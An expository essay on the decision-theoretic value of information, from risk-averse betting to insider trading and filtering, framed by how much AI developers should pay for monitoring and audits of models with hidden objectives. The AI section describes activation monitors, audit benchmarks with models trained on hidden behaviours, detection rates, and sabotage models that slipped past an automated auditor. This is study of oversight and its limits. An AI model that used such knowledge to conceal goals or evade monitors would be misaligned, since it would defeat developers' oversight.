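# Pricing information about a hidden state, and what it implies for how much an AI developer should pay for monitoring

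## What it means to put a price on information

In decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, the value of information is how much better a person can expect to do by choosing after seeing a piece of evidence than by choosing without it. An oil company might estimate this value before paying for a seismic survey of a drilling site, and a manufacturer before paying for a trial run of a new product. AI developers face the same question because a model may act on a hidden objective, meaning a goal that its developer did not intend and cannot read off its ordinary behaviour. The developer can use computing power and staff time to gather evidence about the model's actual objective, but the evidence is noisy and those resources have other uses, so the developer has to judge how much the evidence is worth.

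In decision theory, a hidden state is a fact that affects the payoff but that the decision maker cannot observe directly, such as the amount of oil under a field or the objective of a model. A signal is an observation, usually noisy, whose distribution depends on the hidden state. The decision maker starts with a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state, and updates it by Bayes' rule as signals arrive. The rule multiplies each state's probability by the chance of seeing the signal if that state were true, then rescales the results to add up to one. The value of information is the difference between the expected payoff of the best decision with the signal and without it, before subtracting the signal's cost.

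### A bet that may be declined

Suppose someone is offered a bet that pays +100 or -100 with equal chance, and she can decline it and get 0. Before she decides, a person who knows the outcome offers to tell her for a price. What is the most she should pay?

Suppose first that she is risk-neutral, so that she cares only about the average payoff. Without the tip, accepting averages 0 and declining gives 0. With the tip, she accepts when the bet is going to win and declines when it is going to lose:

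½ × 100 + ½ × 0 = 50

The tip is worth 50 to her.

Most people dislike risk, and the usual way to model this is a utility function, which converts wealth into a score that rises less with each extra unit of wealth. The version relevant here is exponential utility, -exp(-γ × wealth), where γ measures the person's risk aversion. Henderson and Hobson (2004) explain in *Utility Indifference Pricing* that this version is convenient because starting wealth drops out of the calculation. They also call it a strong assumption that starting wealth doesn't matter, since a rich buyer and a poor one are unlikely to value the same thing equally, and they warn that people may be unable to say what their γ is.

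Take γ = 0.01. Without the tip, the two choices score as follows:

Accept: -(½ × e^(-1) + ½ × e^1) ≈ -1.543

Decline: -1

She declines the bet. Its score can be converted back into money as a certainty equivalent, which is the sure amount that a decision maker values as highly as the gamble. Here it is -100 × ln(1.543), or about -43, so she would rather pay 40 than take a bet that is fair on average.

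Now let her buy the tip at a cost C. Half the time she ends with 100 - C and half the time with -C, so her expected utility is

-e^(0.01 × C) × (½ × e^(-1) + ½) ≈ -0.684 × e^(0.01 × C)

Setting this equal to -1, the score for declining without a tip, gives C = -100 × ln(0.684), or about 38. This is her indifference price for the tip. An indifference price is the cost at which buying a signal and going without it give the same expected utility, so it is the most that a buyer should pay. *The Price of Information* (Jaimungal and Shi, 2024) applies the same definition to an investor who can buy news about a share.

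Caution lowers the price of information in this case, from 50 to 38, but it can raise the price in others. The direction depends a good deal on what the buyer would do without the information. *The Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information in a Two-Action Risk-Sensitive Problem* (Bickel, 2008) cites a 1985 proof by Mehrez that a risk-averse buyer never pays more for perfect information than a risk-neutral one when accepting is worth no more on average than rejecting. The declined bet meets that condition, since both options average 0. Bickel's own example falls outside it, because an oil company expects a well to earn $10 million, with a standard deviation of $20 million and a 31% chance of a loss. Perfect information about the well is worth $3.96 million to a risk-neutral company, but $4.90 million to one with a risk aversion of 0.01 per million dollars. The risk-averse company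 would drill even without the information, so the information lets it avoid a possible loss, which matters more to it than to a risk-neutral company.

In the same example, a noisy signal is worth much less than its correlation with the truth might suggest. The company can buy a seismic survey whose results have a correlation of 0.5 with the true value of the well. By Bickel's formulas, the survey is worth about $0.83 million to the risk-neutral company and $1.26 million to the cautious one, which is roughly a fifth and a quarter of what perfect information is worth to each, rather than half. The survey costs $2 million, so neither company should buy it.

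### When information is worth nothing

Everything else in the subject rests on one rule. For a single decision maker facing nature, free information never hurts, and it is worth nothing unless some possible result would change the decision. The proof, which Skyrms sets out in *The Value of Knowledge*, comes down to the order of two operations. Someone who chooses now averages over everything she does not know and then picks the best act:

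max over acts of [ Σ over results and states of P(result | state) × P(state) × U(act, state) ]

Someone who looks first picks the best act separately for each result, and the average comes afterwards:

Σ over results of [ max over acts of Σ over states of P(result | state) × P(state) × U(act, state) ]

The second quantity can never be smaller than the first, because a person who has looked can still do what she would have done without looking. If the same act is best whatever the result, the two are equal and the information has no value.

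In the bet, for example, a perfect tip would be worth nothing to the person if she could not decline, even if she were eager to hear it. A noisy tip can also be worth nothing, even though it improves her knowledge. If the tip is right 70% of the time, a risk-neutral buyer who hears "win" accepts a bet that now averages +40, so the tip is worth 20 to her. The buyer with γ = 0.01 hears "win" and still declines because she is too averse to a 30% chance of losing 100, so the tip is worth nothing to her. The tip has value to her only if it is right more than about 73% of the time. At 80%, she would pay about 8, compared with 30 for the risk-neutral buyer.

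The theorem is limited to a decision maker "facing nature" because, as Skyrms makes explicit, looking must not change the state or the available acts. His example, from a comedy routine, is a man who checks that a match is dry by lighting it. The decision maker must also expect to revise her belief properly and to choose well afterwards. The theorem fails in evidential decision theory, which judges an act partly by what the act would be evidence of. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if the prediction was that the player would take that box alone and leave a visible thousand dollars behind. A follower of evidential decision theory would presumably refuse a free look inside the closed box, because she knows that she would take both boxes after looking, and taking both is evidence that the million is not there.

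The result is usually named after the statistician I. J. Good, who published a short proof in 1967, but it is older. Frank Ramsey sketched a version in an unpublished note in the 1920s, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds another forerunner in a paper Hosiasson published in 1931. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer turned the theorem into a working method in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), which covers how to calculate, before collecting a sample, how much it should improve a decision. One of the problems they studied was the choice between accepting and rejecting an uncertain prospect, which is the form of the declined bet.

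In "Information Value Theory" (1966), Ronald Howard considered a construction company bidding for a contract that will go to the lowest bidder. The company knows neither its own costs nor its rivals' bids. Howard imagined a clairvoyant who could reveal the lowest rival bid, and reasoned that the company should pay at most the amount by which this knowledge would raise its expected profit. In "A Note on Information Value Theory for Experiments Defined in Extensive Form" (1974), Ponssard called the idea a cornerstone of decision analysis. He noted that the value of information is the most a buyer should pay for an experiment if the buyer's utility is linear in money, and that it never exceeds the value of perfect information. In an example he takes from Raiffa and Schlaifer, perfect information is worth 70, but the experiment on offer is worth only 25.25.

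### What an AI developer can buy

A developer who wants evidence about a model's objectives has two main things to buy. One is a monitor, a system (often another model) that reads a model's actions, reasoning or activations (the numbers inside the network as it runs) while the model is in use, and scores them for suspicion. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system with several stages. Small classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token, the unit in which it produces text, and pass anything doubtful to slower and more expensive automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff, who must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The earlier stages are valuable because they can lead to this pause.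 By the rule above, a monitor whose alarms never led anyone to stop anything would be worth nothing, however accurate it was.

The other purchase is an audit, a bounded search for hidden objectives in a model, usually done before deployment. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes the audit of the company's model Claude Opus 4 as a systematic investigation into its "alignment-relevant propensities", which include sycophancy. Human investigators, AI agents or both can do an audit.

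Two numbers describe the quality of either signal. The detection rate is the share of bad cases that a monitor or audit flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Both are needed to judge a signal, because a monitor that flags 90% of bad cases and 90% of harmless ones gives the developer no reason to change their belief about a flagged case. Most monitors produce a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which a score counts as a flag. Lowering the threshold catches more bad cases but raises more false alarms. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) sets a limit on false alarms, such as 10% of ordinary harmless traffic, and then measures how much misuse each monitor catches. Some monitors cannot meet any reasonable limit. In one of the benchmark's tests, 63% of the harmless records received the highest possible suspicion score,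 so any threshold that flagged anything would flag all of those records too.

Audits are noisy too. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. An AI investigator questioned each model and then submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool, in which a helper model wrote many varied openings for the audited model to continue. These figures are roughly detection rates. They don't measure the false alarm rate, because every model in the set had a hidden behaviour.

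Good's theorem assumes a decision maker who interprets every signal correctly, so it is consistent with a result in *AuditBench* in which an investigator did worse with more information. One tool altered the target's internal activity to make it more honest and showed the investigator both the normal and the altered reply. The tool lowered the success rate to 22.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues report that their investigator sometimes struggled to tell signal from noise or failed to turn evidence into a hypothesis. The investigator also had a limit of 25,000 tokens, so using a poor tool left less room for better questions. Real auditors usually face the same trade-off, even when the tool is free.

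The more visible costs are compute, staff time and delay. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly a fifth to the computing bill for the activity it covers. Staff are still needed to judge alarms and read transcripts. In an experiment that Anthropic reported in January 2026, its automated auditor working alone exposed only one of three models built to commit sabotage, and a person had to read the most suspicious transcripts to catch the other two. Delay is harder to price because its cost depends on what the company would otherwise have done with the time. OpenAI, for example, halted one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it secured its research systems and extended its monitoring. A developer has to compare its indifference price with the sum of all three costs.

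### Acting on partial information

A developer who buys no monitor still learns something from user complaints, odd behaviour that engineers notice, and the model's ordinary output as it accumulates. In control theory, the mathematics of steering a system over time, a decision maker acts under partial information when she sees the state only through incomplete or noisy measurements. The survey *On some recent aspects of stochastic control and their applications* gives the example of an investor who sees an asset's price but not its underlying rate of return, and has to choose her holdings from the price alone.

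The standard approach is to replace the hidden state with the decision maker's belief about it, which she does know. A filter is a rule that turns the observations so far into a current belief about a hidden state that may be changing. Once she has a filter, she can treat the belief as the state of the problem and choose the best act for each belief. This makes the problem more complex, because a belief is a probability distribution where the state may have been a single number, and exact solutions are rare. Some acts are also useful partly for what they reveal, and *A Pontryagin Maximum Principle on the Belief Space for Continuous-Time Optimal Control* (2025) describes the resulting balance between regulating a system and probing it. For example, a developer who first releases a model to a small group of users earns less from it for a while but learns more about it before the stakes rise.

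The price of information also depends on what the buyer would learn without it. The investor in Jaimungal and Shi who turns down the news can still estimate the hidden state from the share price. The most she should pay for the news is its gain over that estimate, which is less than its gain over complete ignorance. Similarly, a monitor has an indifference price of zero if it only provides information that the developer would have learned from ordinary use in time to act on it.

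## The price of a signal in a single trade

The bet in the previous section had a fixed stake, so the buyer could only accept or decline it. A trader in a financial market also chooses how much to stake, and this changes how the price of news depends on her dislike of risk. Jaimungal and Shi begin with the simplest case, in which she trades once and waits for the outcome.

### The model

A share has a known price today. By the end of the period its price changes by

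price change = μ + Y + Z

The first term, μ, is steady growth that everyone knows about. Y is the hidden state, the part of the change that somebody could know in advance. It has a normal distribution with mean y and standard deviation σY. Z is noise that nobody can foresee, also normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation σZ. The trader knows all these parameters but neither Y nor Z. She starts with wealth x and chooses how many shares to hold, φ. This position can be any size, and it can be negative, meaning she sells borrowed shares and gains if the price falls. Interest rates are zero, and her own trading does not move the price.

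Before choosing φ, she can pay an agency an amount C to tell her the exact value of Y. Jaimungal and Shi picture the agency as a group of informed traders whom regulation bars from the market but who can sell part of what they know. Her indifference price is therefore also the most the agency can charge her. Banek and Kulikowski (2003), in *Information pricing for portfolio optimization*, earlier looked for a fair price for analysts' reports on investment returns, but they described the investor's preferences differently.

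The derivation relies on a convenient property of exponential utility. If a gamble has a normally distributed payoff, its certainty equivalent is

mean - (γ/2) × variance

so each unit of variance costs the trader γ/2 in money.

### The best position with and without the news

Without the news, a position of φ shares has a mean profit of φ(μ + y) and a variance of φ²(σY² + σZ²). The trader therefore maximises

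φ(μ + y) - (γ/2) × φ²(σY² + σZ²)

The expected profit grows in proportion to the position while the cost of risk grows with its square, so there is a best size:

φ without news = (μ + y) / (γ(σY² + σZ²))

Substituting this back shows that the chance to trade is worth (μ + y)² / (2γ(σY² + σZ²)) to her. Her expected utility is

-exp( -γx - (μ + y)² / (2(σY² + σZ²)) )

If she buys the news, Y stops being a risk and becomes part of the expected profit. Only Z remains uncertain, and the same calculation gives

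φ with news = (μ + Y) / (γσZ²)

Once she has heard Y, the chance to trade is worth (μ + Y)² / (2γσZ²). But she has to decide whether to buy before she hears it, so she must average her utility over all the values that Y might take:

-exp(-γ(x - C)) × E[ exp( -(μ + Y)² / (2σZ²) ) ]

The average is a standard integral for a normal variable, and it equals

exp( -(μ + y)² / (2(σY² + σZ²)) ) / √(1 + σY²/σZ²)

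To find the indifference price, set the two expected utilities equal. The terms in x and in μ + y are the same on both sides and cancel, which leaves exp(γC) = √(1 + σY²/σZ²), or

C = (1/2γ) × ln(1 + σY²/σZ²)

Suppose μ = 0.05, y = 0, σY = 0.1, σZ = 0.05 and γ = 0.1, the values Jaimungal and Shi use in a numerical example for a longer version of the model. Without the news, the trader buys 40 shares, and the chance to trade is worth 1 to her. With the news, she holds 200 + 4,000 × Y shares. She holds 600 shares if Y is one standard deviation above its mean and sells 200 short if it is one below. The news is worth (1/0.2) × ln 5, or about 8.05.

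The most she would pay is much less than the increase in her average profit, from 2 to 50, because of risk. The noise Z makes her large positions dangerous, and after allowing for it the chance to trade is worth 25 on average once she has heard Y. The value falls further because she doesn't know in advance what she will hear. If Y is -0.05, the share has no expected gain or loss and she has nothing to trade on. If Y is 0.1, the chance to trade is worth 45. A buyer with γ = 0.1 values this gamble over possible news at about 9.05. She could have had 1 of that without paying, so she would pay at most about 8.05 for the news.

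The price of the news depends on σY and σZ only through their ratio, so it doesn't matter how widely the share price swings overall. If every term in the share's price change were twice as large, the trader would hold half as many shares and face the same gamble in money. The price of the news rises slowly when the news is already informative. Doubling σY to 0.2 quadruples the variance of Y but raises the price only from 8.05 to 14.17. The price still has no upper limit, because as σZ shrinks towards zero, the news comes close to guaranteeing a profit on a position of any size.

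### News with errors in it

Real news about a hidden state is rarely exact, but Jaimungal and Shi price only exact news in the single trade. This report extends their result to inexact news by reusing their theorem.

Suppose the agency sells a noisy reading of Y, with a normally distributed error that is independent of everything else. After seeing it, the trader has a better estimate of Y, but some variance remains. Call this remaining variance v. It lies between 0, when the reading is exact, and σY², when the reading is useless. The reading splits Y into two independent parts. One is her new estimate, which she now knows and which had a variance of σY² - v before she looked. The other is the error in that estimate, which has variance v and which she can treat as additional market noise. The problem therefore has the same form as before, with σY² - v in place of σY² and v + σZ² in place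 of σZ². The price becomes

C = (1/2γ) × ln( (σY² + σZ²) / (v + σZ²) )

The numerator is the variance of the price change before she sees the signal, and the denominator is its variance afterwards. With the same parameters as before, the prices are:

| Share of Y's variance that the signal removes | Remaining variance v | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0100 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.0050 | 2.55 |
| 75% | 0.0025 | 4.58 |
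| 90% | 0.0010 | 6.36 |
| 100% | 0 | 8.05 |

A signal that removes half the variance of Y is worth less than a third as much as learning Y exactly. Removing the other half adds 5.49, more than twice the value of the first half, because a trader who faces little remaining risk can take a much larger position.

In this model, each further reading is worth less than the one before. It removes less variance, and that always outweighs the rising value of precision. Suppose each reading has an independent error with the same variance as Y. One reading leaves half the variance, two leave a third and three leave a quarter. The first reading is then worth 2.55, the second adds 1.26 and the third adds 0.77.

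### The link to mutual information

The price of a noisy signal has a simple interpretation in information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s. The mutual information between two uncertain quantities A and B measures how much knowing one of them reveals about the other. Ankirchner, Dereich and Imkeller (2006), in *The Shannon Information of Filtrations and the Additional Logarithmic Utility of Insiders*, define it by comparing the actual joint distribution of the pair with the one they would have if they were independent:

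I(A, B) = E[ ln( p(A, B) / (p(A) × p(B)) ) ]

The mutual information between A and B is zero when they are independent and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, learning the result of a fair coin toss provides ln 2, or about 0.693.

If A and B are jointly normal, the definition reduces to half the logarithm of a ratio of variances:

I(A, B) = ½ × ln( variance of B before seeing A / variance of B after seeing A )

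Setting A to be the signal and B the price change gives the price formula of the last subsection without its factor of 1/γ. Therefore

indifference price = I(signal, price change) / γ

The exact news in the example carries about 0.805 of information about the price change. Dividing that by 0.1 gives about 8.05. This identity is also derived here.

The price of a signal depends on how much information it carries about the price change, rather than about the hidden state Y. An exact reading of Y carries infinite information about Y, because Y is continuous and the reading gives every decimal place. But most of those decimals don't help the trader predict her payoff, because the noise Z is much larger than they are.

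The identity depends on the normal distribution. Suppose a trader with γ = 0.01 can bet any sum on either side of a fair coin at even odds, and can buy a tip that is right 80% of the time. After the tip, her best stake is about 69, and her indifference price for the tip is 22.3. The mutual information between the tip and the coin is 0.193, so dividing by γ would give 19.3. If the tip were always right, she would bet without limit and the price would be infinite, although the mutual information would be only 0.693. Ankirchner and colleagues remark that utility functions other than the logarithm correspond to other measures of information. Exponential utility still leads to Shannon's measure in the single trade because the uncertainty is normal and the trader's profit is proportional to the price change.

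### Why wealth and expectations drop out

As with the earlier bet, starting wealth has no effect on the price, because exponential utility turns it into a common factor, exp(-γx), which multiplies the utility of every outcome with or without the news. *Investment in Financial Information and Portfolio Performance*, an *Economica* article that draws on surveys of an Italian bank's customers, argues for the more usual view that wealthier investors have a stronger incentive to pay for information. It argues that more risk-tolerant investors do too. The model gives the same result for risk tolerance, but it can reproduce the effect of wealth only if richer people have a lower γ.

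The prior mean drops out for a less obvious reason. A trader who already expects the share to do very well would pay the same for the news as one who expects no gain from it. Without the news, she buys shares until the expected gain from one more is exactly offset by the risk it adds. At that point a small extra purchase or sale is worth nothing to her, just as it would be if the share had no expected gain. A higher prior mean changes this starting position. The news then lets her buy or sell from there, and the value of doing so depends on how far the news is likely to move her estimate, which the prior mean does not affect.

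The same thing happens in a model with a different utility function. Yang, Ewald and Wang (2011), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Value of Information*, study an investor with logarithmic utility who trades throughout a period of length T without knowing the share's average rate of return. If that rate is constant, and has a prior variance of γ0, they find that learning it raises her expected utility by

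½ × ln(1 + γ0 × T/σ²)

where σ is the volatility of the share. Over the whole period, the unknown rate contributes a variance of γ0 × T² to the return and the noise contributes σ² × T. The fraction is therefore the same signal-to-noise ratio as in the single trade, and the prior mean is again absent. In a more general version, where the rate drifts over time, Yang and colleagues find that a constant term in the drift has no effect on the value either. Their explanation is that this term doesn't multiply anything uncertain.

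This result holds only if the trader can adjust her position freely. The prior expectation mattered a great deal for the oil company in the previous section, which could only choose whether or not to drill.

### Why a cautious trader pays less

The price is inversely proportional to γ, so a trader who is twice as risk-averse pays half as much. Her best positions are also half as large. With γ = 0.2 instead of 0.1, she buys 20 shares without the news and 100 + 2,000 × Y with it. This halves every gain and loss, so the news is worth about 4.02 to her.

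Caution reduced the price by less than a quarter in the earlier bet, where the stake was fixed, and raised it in the oil company's case. Unlike those buyers, the trader can always respond to risk by shrinking the stake, and the information can add less value when the stake is smaller.

The formula also has no sensible limit for a risk-neutral trader, because her position and the price of the signal both grow without bound as γ falls towards zero. In practice, constraints such as a borrowing limit or the effect of her own orders on the market price would limit her position. The formula includes neither, so it is least reliable for the traders to whom it assigns the highest prices.

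### From Kelly's gambler to the insider

The link between information and gambling profits is older than the modern theory of insider trading. In "A New Interpretation of Information Rate" (1956), John Kelly considered a gambler who receives tips over an unreliable private wire and wants her wealth to grow as fast as possible over many bets, which amounts to maximising the expected logarithm of her wealth. He showed that, at fair odds, the tips raise her growth rate by exactly the mutual information between the tip and the result.

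A coin toss is enough to check this. If the tip is right 80% of the time, her best policy is to stake 60% of her wealth on it. Four times in five she multiplies her wealth by 1.6, and otherwise by 0.4:

0.8 × ln 1.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.4 ≈ 0.193

This is the mutual information given earlier for the same tip. Without the tip, she has no reason to bet at fair odds, so her wealth doesn't change.

Kelly's result measures the benefit as a growth rate, but a buyer needs a price. Amendinger, Becherer and Schweizer (2003), in *A monetary value for initial information in portfolio optimization*, supplied one for an investor who can learn something before she starts trading. Their "fair value" is the indifference price, and they calculate it for several common utility functions in a complete market, where an investor can trade to produce any payoff that depends on future prices. Chau, Cosso and Fontana (2019),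 in *The Value of Informational Arbitrage*, trace the idea back to work in information economics from 1968 onwards.

For a logarithmic investor the conversion into money is short. If the information adds I to her expected log wealth, she is indifferent when ln(x - C) + I = ln x, so

C = x × (1 - e^(-I))

Kelly's gambler should therefore pay up to 17.5% of her wealth for the 80% tip. The most she should pay is a fixed share of her wealth, whereas for a trader with exponential utility it is a fixed sum.

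Ankirchner and colleagues extend Kelly's result by comparing an ordinary trader, who sees only past prices, with an insider who also knows something about the future. In a complete market, extra knowledge that the insider has from the start raises her expected log wealth by the mutual information between that knowledge and the whole future path of prices. Earlier authors had found this link in particular cases. Ankirchner and colleagues also cover an insider who learns gradually, by dividing the period into short intervals and adding up the information she gains in each.

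In one example, an insider knows only whether the price will rise above a certain level during the year. Her information gain is the entropy of that yes-or-no question, which measures how uncertain the answer was beforehand. If the chance of a yes was 50%, the gain is 0.693, and by the conversion above she would pay half her wealth to know the answer. If the chance was 10%, the gain is 0.325 and she would pay about 28%.

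The first of these prices does not depend on logarithmic utility. Chau and colleagues analyse a share with no expected gain and an investor who can learn whether it will finish the year above about 61% of its starting price, which has an even chance of happening in their model. Without this knowledge, a risk-averse investor does best to keep her money in cash. If she knows the answer, she can trade so that she receives a payoff only in the outcome that will happen. This costs half of what it pays, so she doubles her money without risk. She would therefore give up to half her wealth to learn the answer, however strongly she dislikes risk. Chau and colleagues assume that she can never go into debt. They find that when information makes riskless profits possible, its value rises with the amount of borrowing allowed.

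Entropy also ranks information for a wider class of buyers. *Entropy and the value of information for investors* (Cabrales, Gossner and Serrano, 2013) considers investors who fear ruin and who face investments that offer no riskless profit. It compares two sources of information by whether an investor who would buy the first at some price would also buy the second at that price. This comparison can rank any two sources, and the better one always reduces the entropy of the investor's beliefs by more, whatever her wealth or preferences. The result does not give a price. It also excludes the trader in Jaimungal and Shi, because exponential utility assigns no special penalty to losing everything.

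Outside these favourable cases, the price depends on more details. Janke (2016), in *Utility Maximization and Indifference Value under Risk and Information Constraints*, models a stock whose average return and volatility both change at a random date, for example when a central bank changes interest rates. An investor may know the date in advance, recognise the change when it happens, or have to infer it from stock prices. Janke obtains an explicit price for the information only for particular utility functions. For the one he works out in full, the price is a fraction of the investor's wealth, as it was for the logarithmic investor.

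If the investor learns the date at the start, Janke's price is random because it depends on which date she hears. The same is true in the single trade, where the chance to trade could be worth 0 or 45 depending on Y. A price that varies with the news is useful for judging a purchase afterwards, but a seller could not quote it without revealing the news. Jaimungal and Shi avoid this problem by averaging over Y before they solve for the price.

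The value of a signal can also depend on what else the buyer owns or owes. *The Value of Partial Information* (Ernst and Mostovyi, 2025) compares three investors in a share whose price occasionally jumps. The first knows nothing about the jumps in advance. The second knows when the next jump will come but not its size. The third doesn't know the time but sees the size of the next jump plus a normally distributed error, the same kind of noisy reading as in the extension above. Each investor also has a stream of income or liabilities, such as wages or payments due under a contract.

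Ernst and Mostovyi calculate what the stream is worth to each investor and measure the value of the information by how much it changes that figure. The same signal is worth different amounts for different streams, and nothing for some. Two investors with the same utility function, wealth and news may therefore value the news differently because their commitments outside the market differ.

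## The price of a signal over time, and when to buy it

The trader in the previous section made one decision and then waited, so she could not learn anything for herself. Jaimungal and Shi extend their model to a trader who can change her position at any moment and estimate the hidden state from the share price. She should therefore pay only for what the news adds to that estimate, and she also has to decide when to start paying.

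### A hidden state that moves

Trading runs from time 0 to time T. In each short interval of length dt, the share price and the hidden state change by

price change = (μ + Y) × dt + σz × (random shock)

change in Y = σy × (separate random shock)

Both shocks are normally distributed with mean zero and variance dt, and are independent of each other and of everything that came before. Y is now a drift, the part of the share's current rate of growth that the trader cannot see. It wanders with no tendency to return to any particular level. The parameter σy determines how fast it wanders, and σz determines how much noise hides it. The trader knows μ, σy and σz, as well as y, the value of Y at time 0.

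If she subscribes, the agency tells her the exact value of Y at each moment, but it cannot tell her where Y will go next. She knows only the share's current expected growth, unlike the insider in the usual models of insider trading, who knows something about the share's final price.

The numbers below use the parameters of the single trade (μ = 0.05, y = 0, σy = 0.1, σz = 0.05 and γ = 0.1), with T = 1. The results are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because Y was a fixed addition to the price and is now a rate that keeps changing.

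### How the trader learns from prices

A trader without a subscription needs a filter to form a belief about Y from the prices so far. Because everything in the model is normally distributed, her belief is too, so her estimate of Y (Ŷ) and the variance of her error (P) describe it completely.

At each moment she expects the price to change by (μ + Ŷ) × dt. She compares this with what happens, and the difference is her prediction error. A positive error could mean that Y is higher than she thought, or it could be noise. She therefore moves her estimate by only part of what the error suggests:

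change in Ŷ = (P / σz²) × prediction error

The updating weight, P/σz², is large when she is unsure about Y and small when prices are noisy. In the example, it is about 1.52 halfway through the period. If the price rises over the next hundredth of the period by 0.005 more than she expected (one standard deviation of the noise over that interval), she raises her estimate of Y by about 0.0076.

Two forces act on her uncertainty. It grows because Y keeps wandering, and it shrinks because each price change is informative:

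rate of change of P = σy² - P² / σz²

She starts at P = 0 because she knows y. At first the wandering dominates and P grows. As P rises, she learns more from each price change, until the two forces balance at P = σy × σz. The solution is

P(t) = σy σz tanh(σy t / σz)

where tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, rises almost in a straight line from 0 and then levels off at 1. The formula for P does not appear in Jaimungal and Shi, but it follows directly from their formula for the estimate.

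In the example, the ceiling on P is 0.005, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.071. At the end of the period the typical error is 0.069, so it has almost reached the ceiling. Someone who ignored prices would have a typical error of 0.1 by then, and it would keep growing if the period were longer. Near the ceiling, the filter amounts to a weighted average of past price changes. Older changes get less weight because Y has moved since, and the weight halves every 0.35 of the period.

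Papanicolaou (2018), in *Backward SDEs for Control with Partial Information*, explains why such a filter makes the investment problem easier. Once the investor has extracted all the information in past prices, her prediction errors behave like pure noise. She can therefore treat her estimate as the share's actual expected return and the prediction errors as the risk. In general, however, her belief is an entire probability distribution, which can have any shape, and Papanicolaou shows that the standard equation of control theory then does not apply. It applies in Jaimungal and Shi's model because the belief reduces to Ŷ and P, and P follows a known path.

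### Working backwards from the end

That standard equation is the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation for the value function V, which is the highest expected utility the trader can still reach given the time, her wealth x and what she knows about Y. At time T she has no decisions left, so V is the utility of her wealth, -exp(-γx). The equation gives V at earlier times by working backwards from T.

The principle is that V already includes every gain she can expect from acting well. If she chooses the best position over the next instant, V should therefore stay the same on average, and with any other position it should fall. For a subscriber, this condition is

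∂V/∂t + ½σy² × ∂²V/∂Y² + max over φ of [ φ(μ + Y) × ∂V/∂x + ½σz²φ² × ∂²V/∂x² ] = 0

The first term is the effect of time passing, and the second is the effect of random changes in Y. The bracket contains the effects of holding φ shares, which raise her expected wealth but make it riskier.

The best position is (μ + Y) / (γσz²), as in the single trade.

To find V, Jaimungal and Shi guess that it has the form

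V = -exp( -γx + A(t) × (μ + Y)² + B(t) )

Substituting this guess into the equation leaves two ordinary differential equations:

A′ = 1/(2σz²) - 2σy²A²

B′ = -σy²A

Both functions must equal zero at time T. Solving the equations and converting utility into money gives the value of the chance to trade for a subscriber, before the fee:

(μ + y)² × tanh(σy T/σz) / (2γσyσz) + (1/2γ) × ln cosh(σy T/σz)

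Here cosh(u) is the hyperbolic cosine, (e^u + e^(-u))/2. In the example, the two terms are about 2.4 and 6.6, so the chance to trade with the news is worth about 9.0.

For a trader without the news, Ŷ takes the place of Y, and the equation changes in two ways. The estimate wanders less than Y itself does, especially early on. It also moves together with the share price, because a surprising rise in the price is exactly what makes her raise her estimate. If she is holding shares because she expects growth, an unexpected price rise therefore makes her richer and also improves her opportunities. An unexpected fall does the opposite. Since good and bad luck now come in pairs, she holds fewer shares than her estimate alone would justify:

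φ without news = (μ + Ŷ) / (γσz²) × cosh(σy(T - t)/σz) × cosh(σy t/σz) / cosh(σy T/σz)

The additional factor is 1 at the start, when she knows Y and learns nothing new about its current value from a price change. It is about 0.63 halfway through the example and 1 again at the end, when no later opportunities remain. The subscriber makes no such adjustment, because the shocks to Y are independent of the shocks to the price.

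The same steps then give the value of the chance to trade without the news:

(μ + y)² × tanh(σy T/σz) / (2γσyσz) + (1/2γ) × ln cosh(σy T/σz) - (σy T/(4γσz)) × tanh(σy T/σz)

This is about 4.2 in the example.

### The price for the whole period

The two values differ only in the last term, so the indifference price at time 0 for a subscription that runs until T is

C = (σy/(4γσz)) × T × tanh(σy T/σz)

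In the example, C = (0.1/0.02) × tanh 2, or about 4.82. As in the single trade, starting wealth and the share's expected growth cancel out, and the price is inversely proportional to γ.

The following calculation, which is not in Jaimungal and Shi, shows how much it matters that a trader can see the share price for free. If she never looks at the price and follows a schedule of positions fixed at time 0, her profit is normally distributed, so the mean and variance rule for exponential utility gives the best schedule. That schedule is worth exactly the first term in the formulas above.

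| What the trader observes after time 0 | Value of the chance to trade |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.4 |
| The share price | 4.2 |
| The share price and Y | 9.0 |

The subscription would be worth about 6.6 to a trader who never looks at prices. Watching prices provides 1.8 of this for free, so a trader who watches them should pay at most 4.8 for the subscription. The 6.6 also fits the rule for the single trade, where the price was the mutual information divided by γ. The mutual information between the whole path of Y and the whole path of the share price is ½ × ln cosh(σy T/σz), or about 0.66. The rule fails for the trader who watches prices because she already uses part of that information.

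The price depends on σy, σz and T only through σy T/σz. It grows with the square of T when T is small, because Y has not had time to move far from its known starting value, and in proportion to T when T is large. In the example, the price is 1.90 for half a period, 4.82 for one period and 9.99 for two, and each further period adds about 5.

A less noisy share price raises the price of the news, even though the trader can then learn more about Y for free. Halving σz roughly halves the variance of her error once that variance has reached its ceiling. But the change also lets a trader who knows Y hold four times as many shares, so the remaining error costs her more.

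The result is different when the hidden drift stays fixed. In *Portfolio Selection with Costly Information Acquisition*, Liang, Wang and Xia (2025) study an investor who does not know a share's constant growth rate and can buy a private signal of whatever precision she chooses. In their numerical example, she buys less and less precision as the share's volatility approaches zero, because prices soon reveal almost everything she needs to know and the drift does not change afterwards. A wandering drift keeps creating new uncertainty, which prices can only partly remove.

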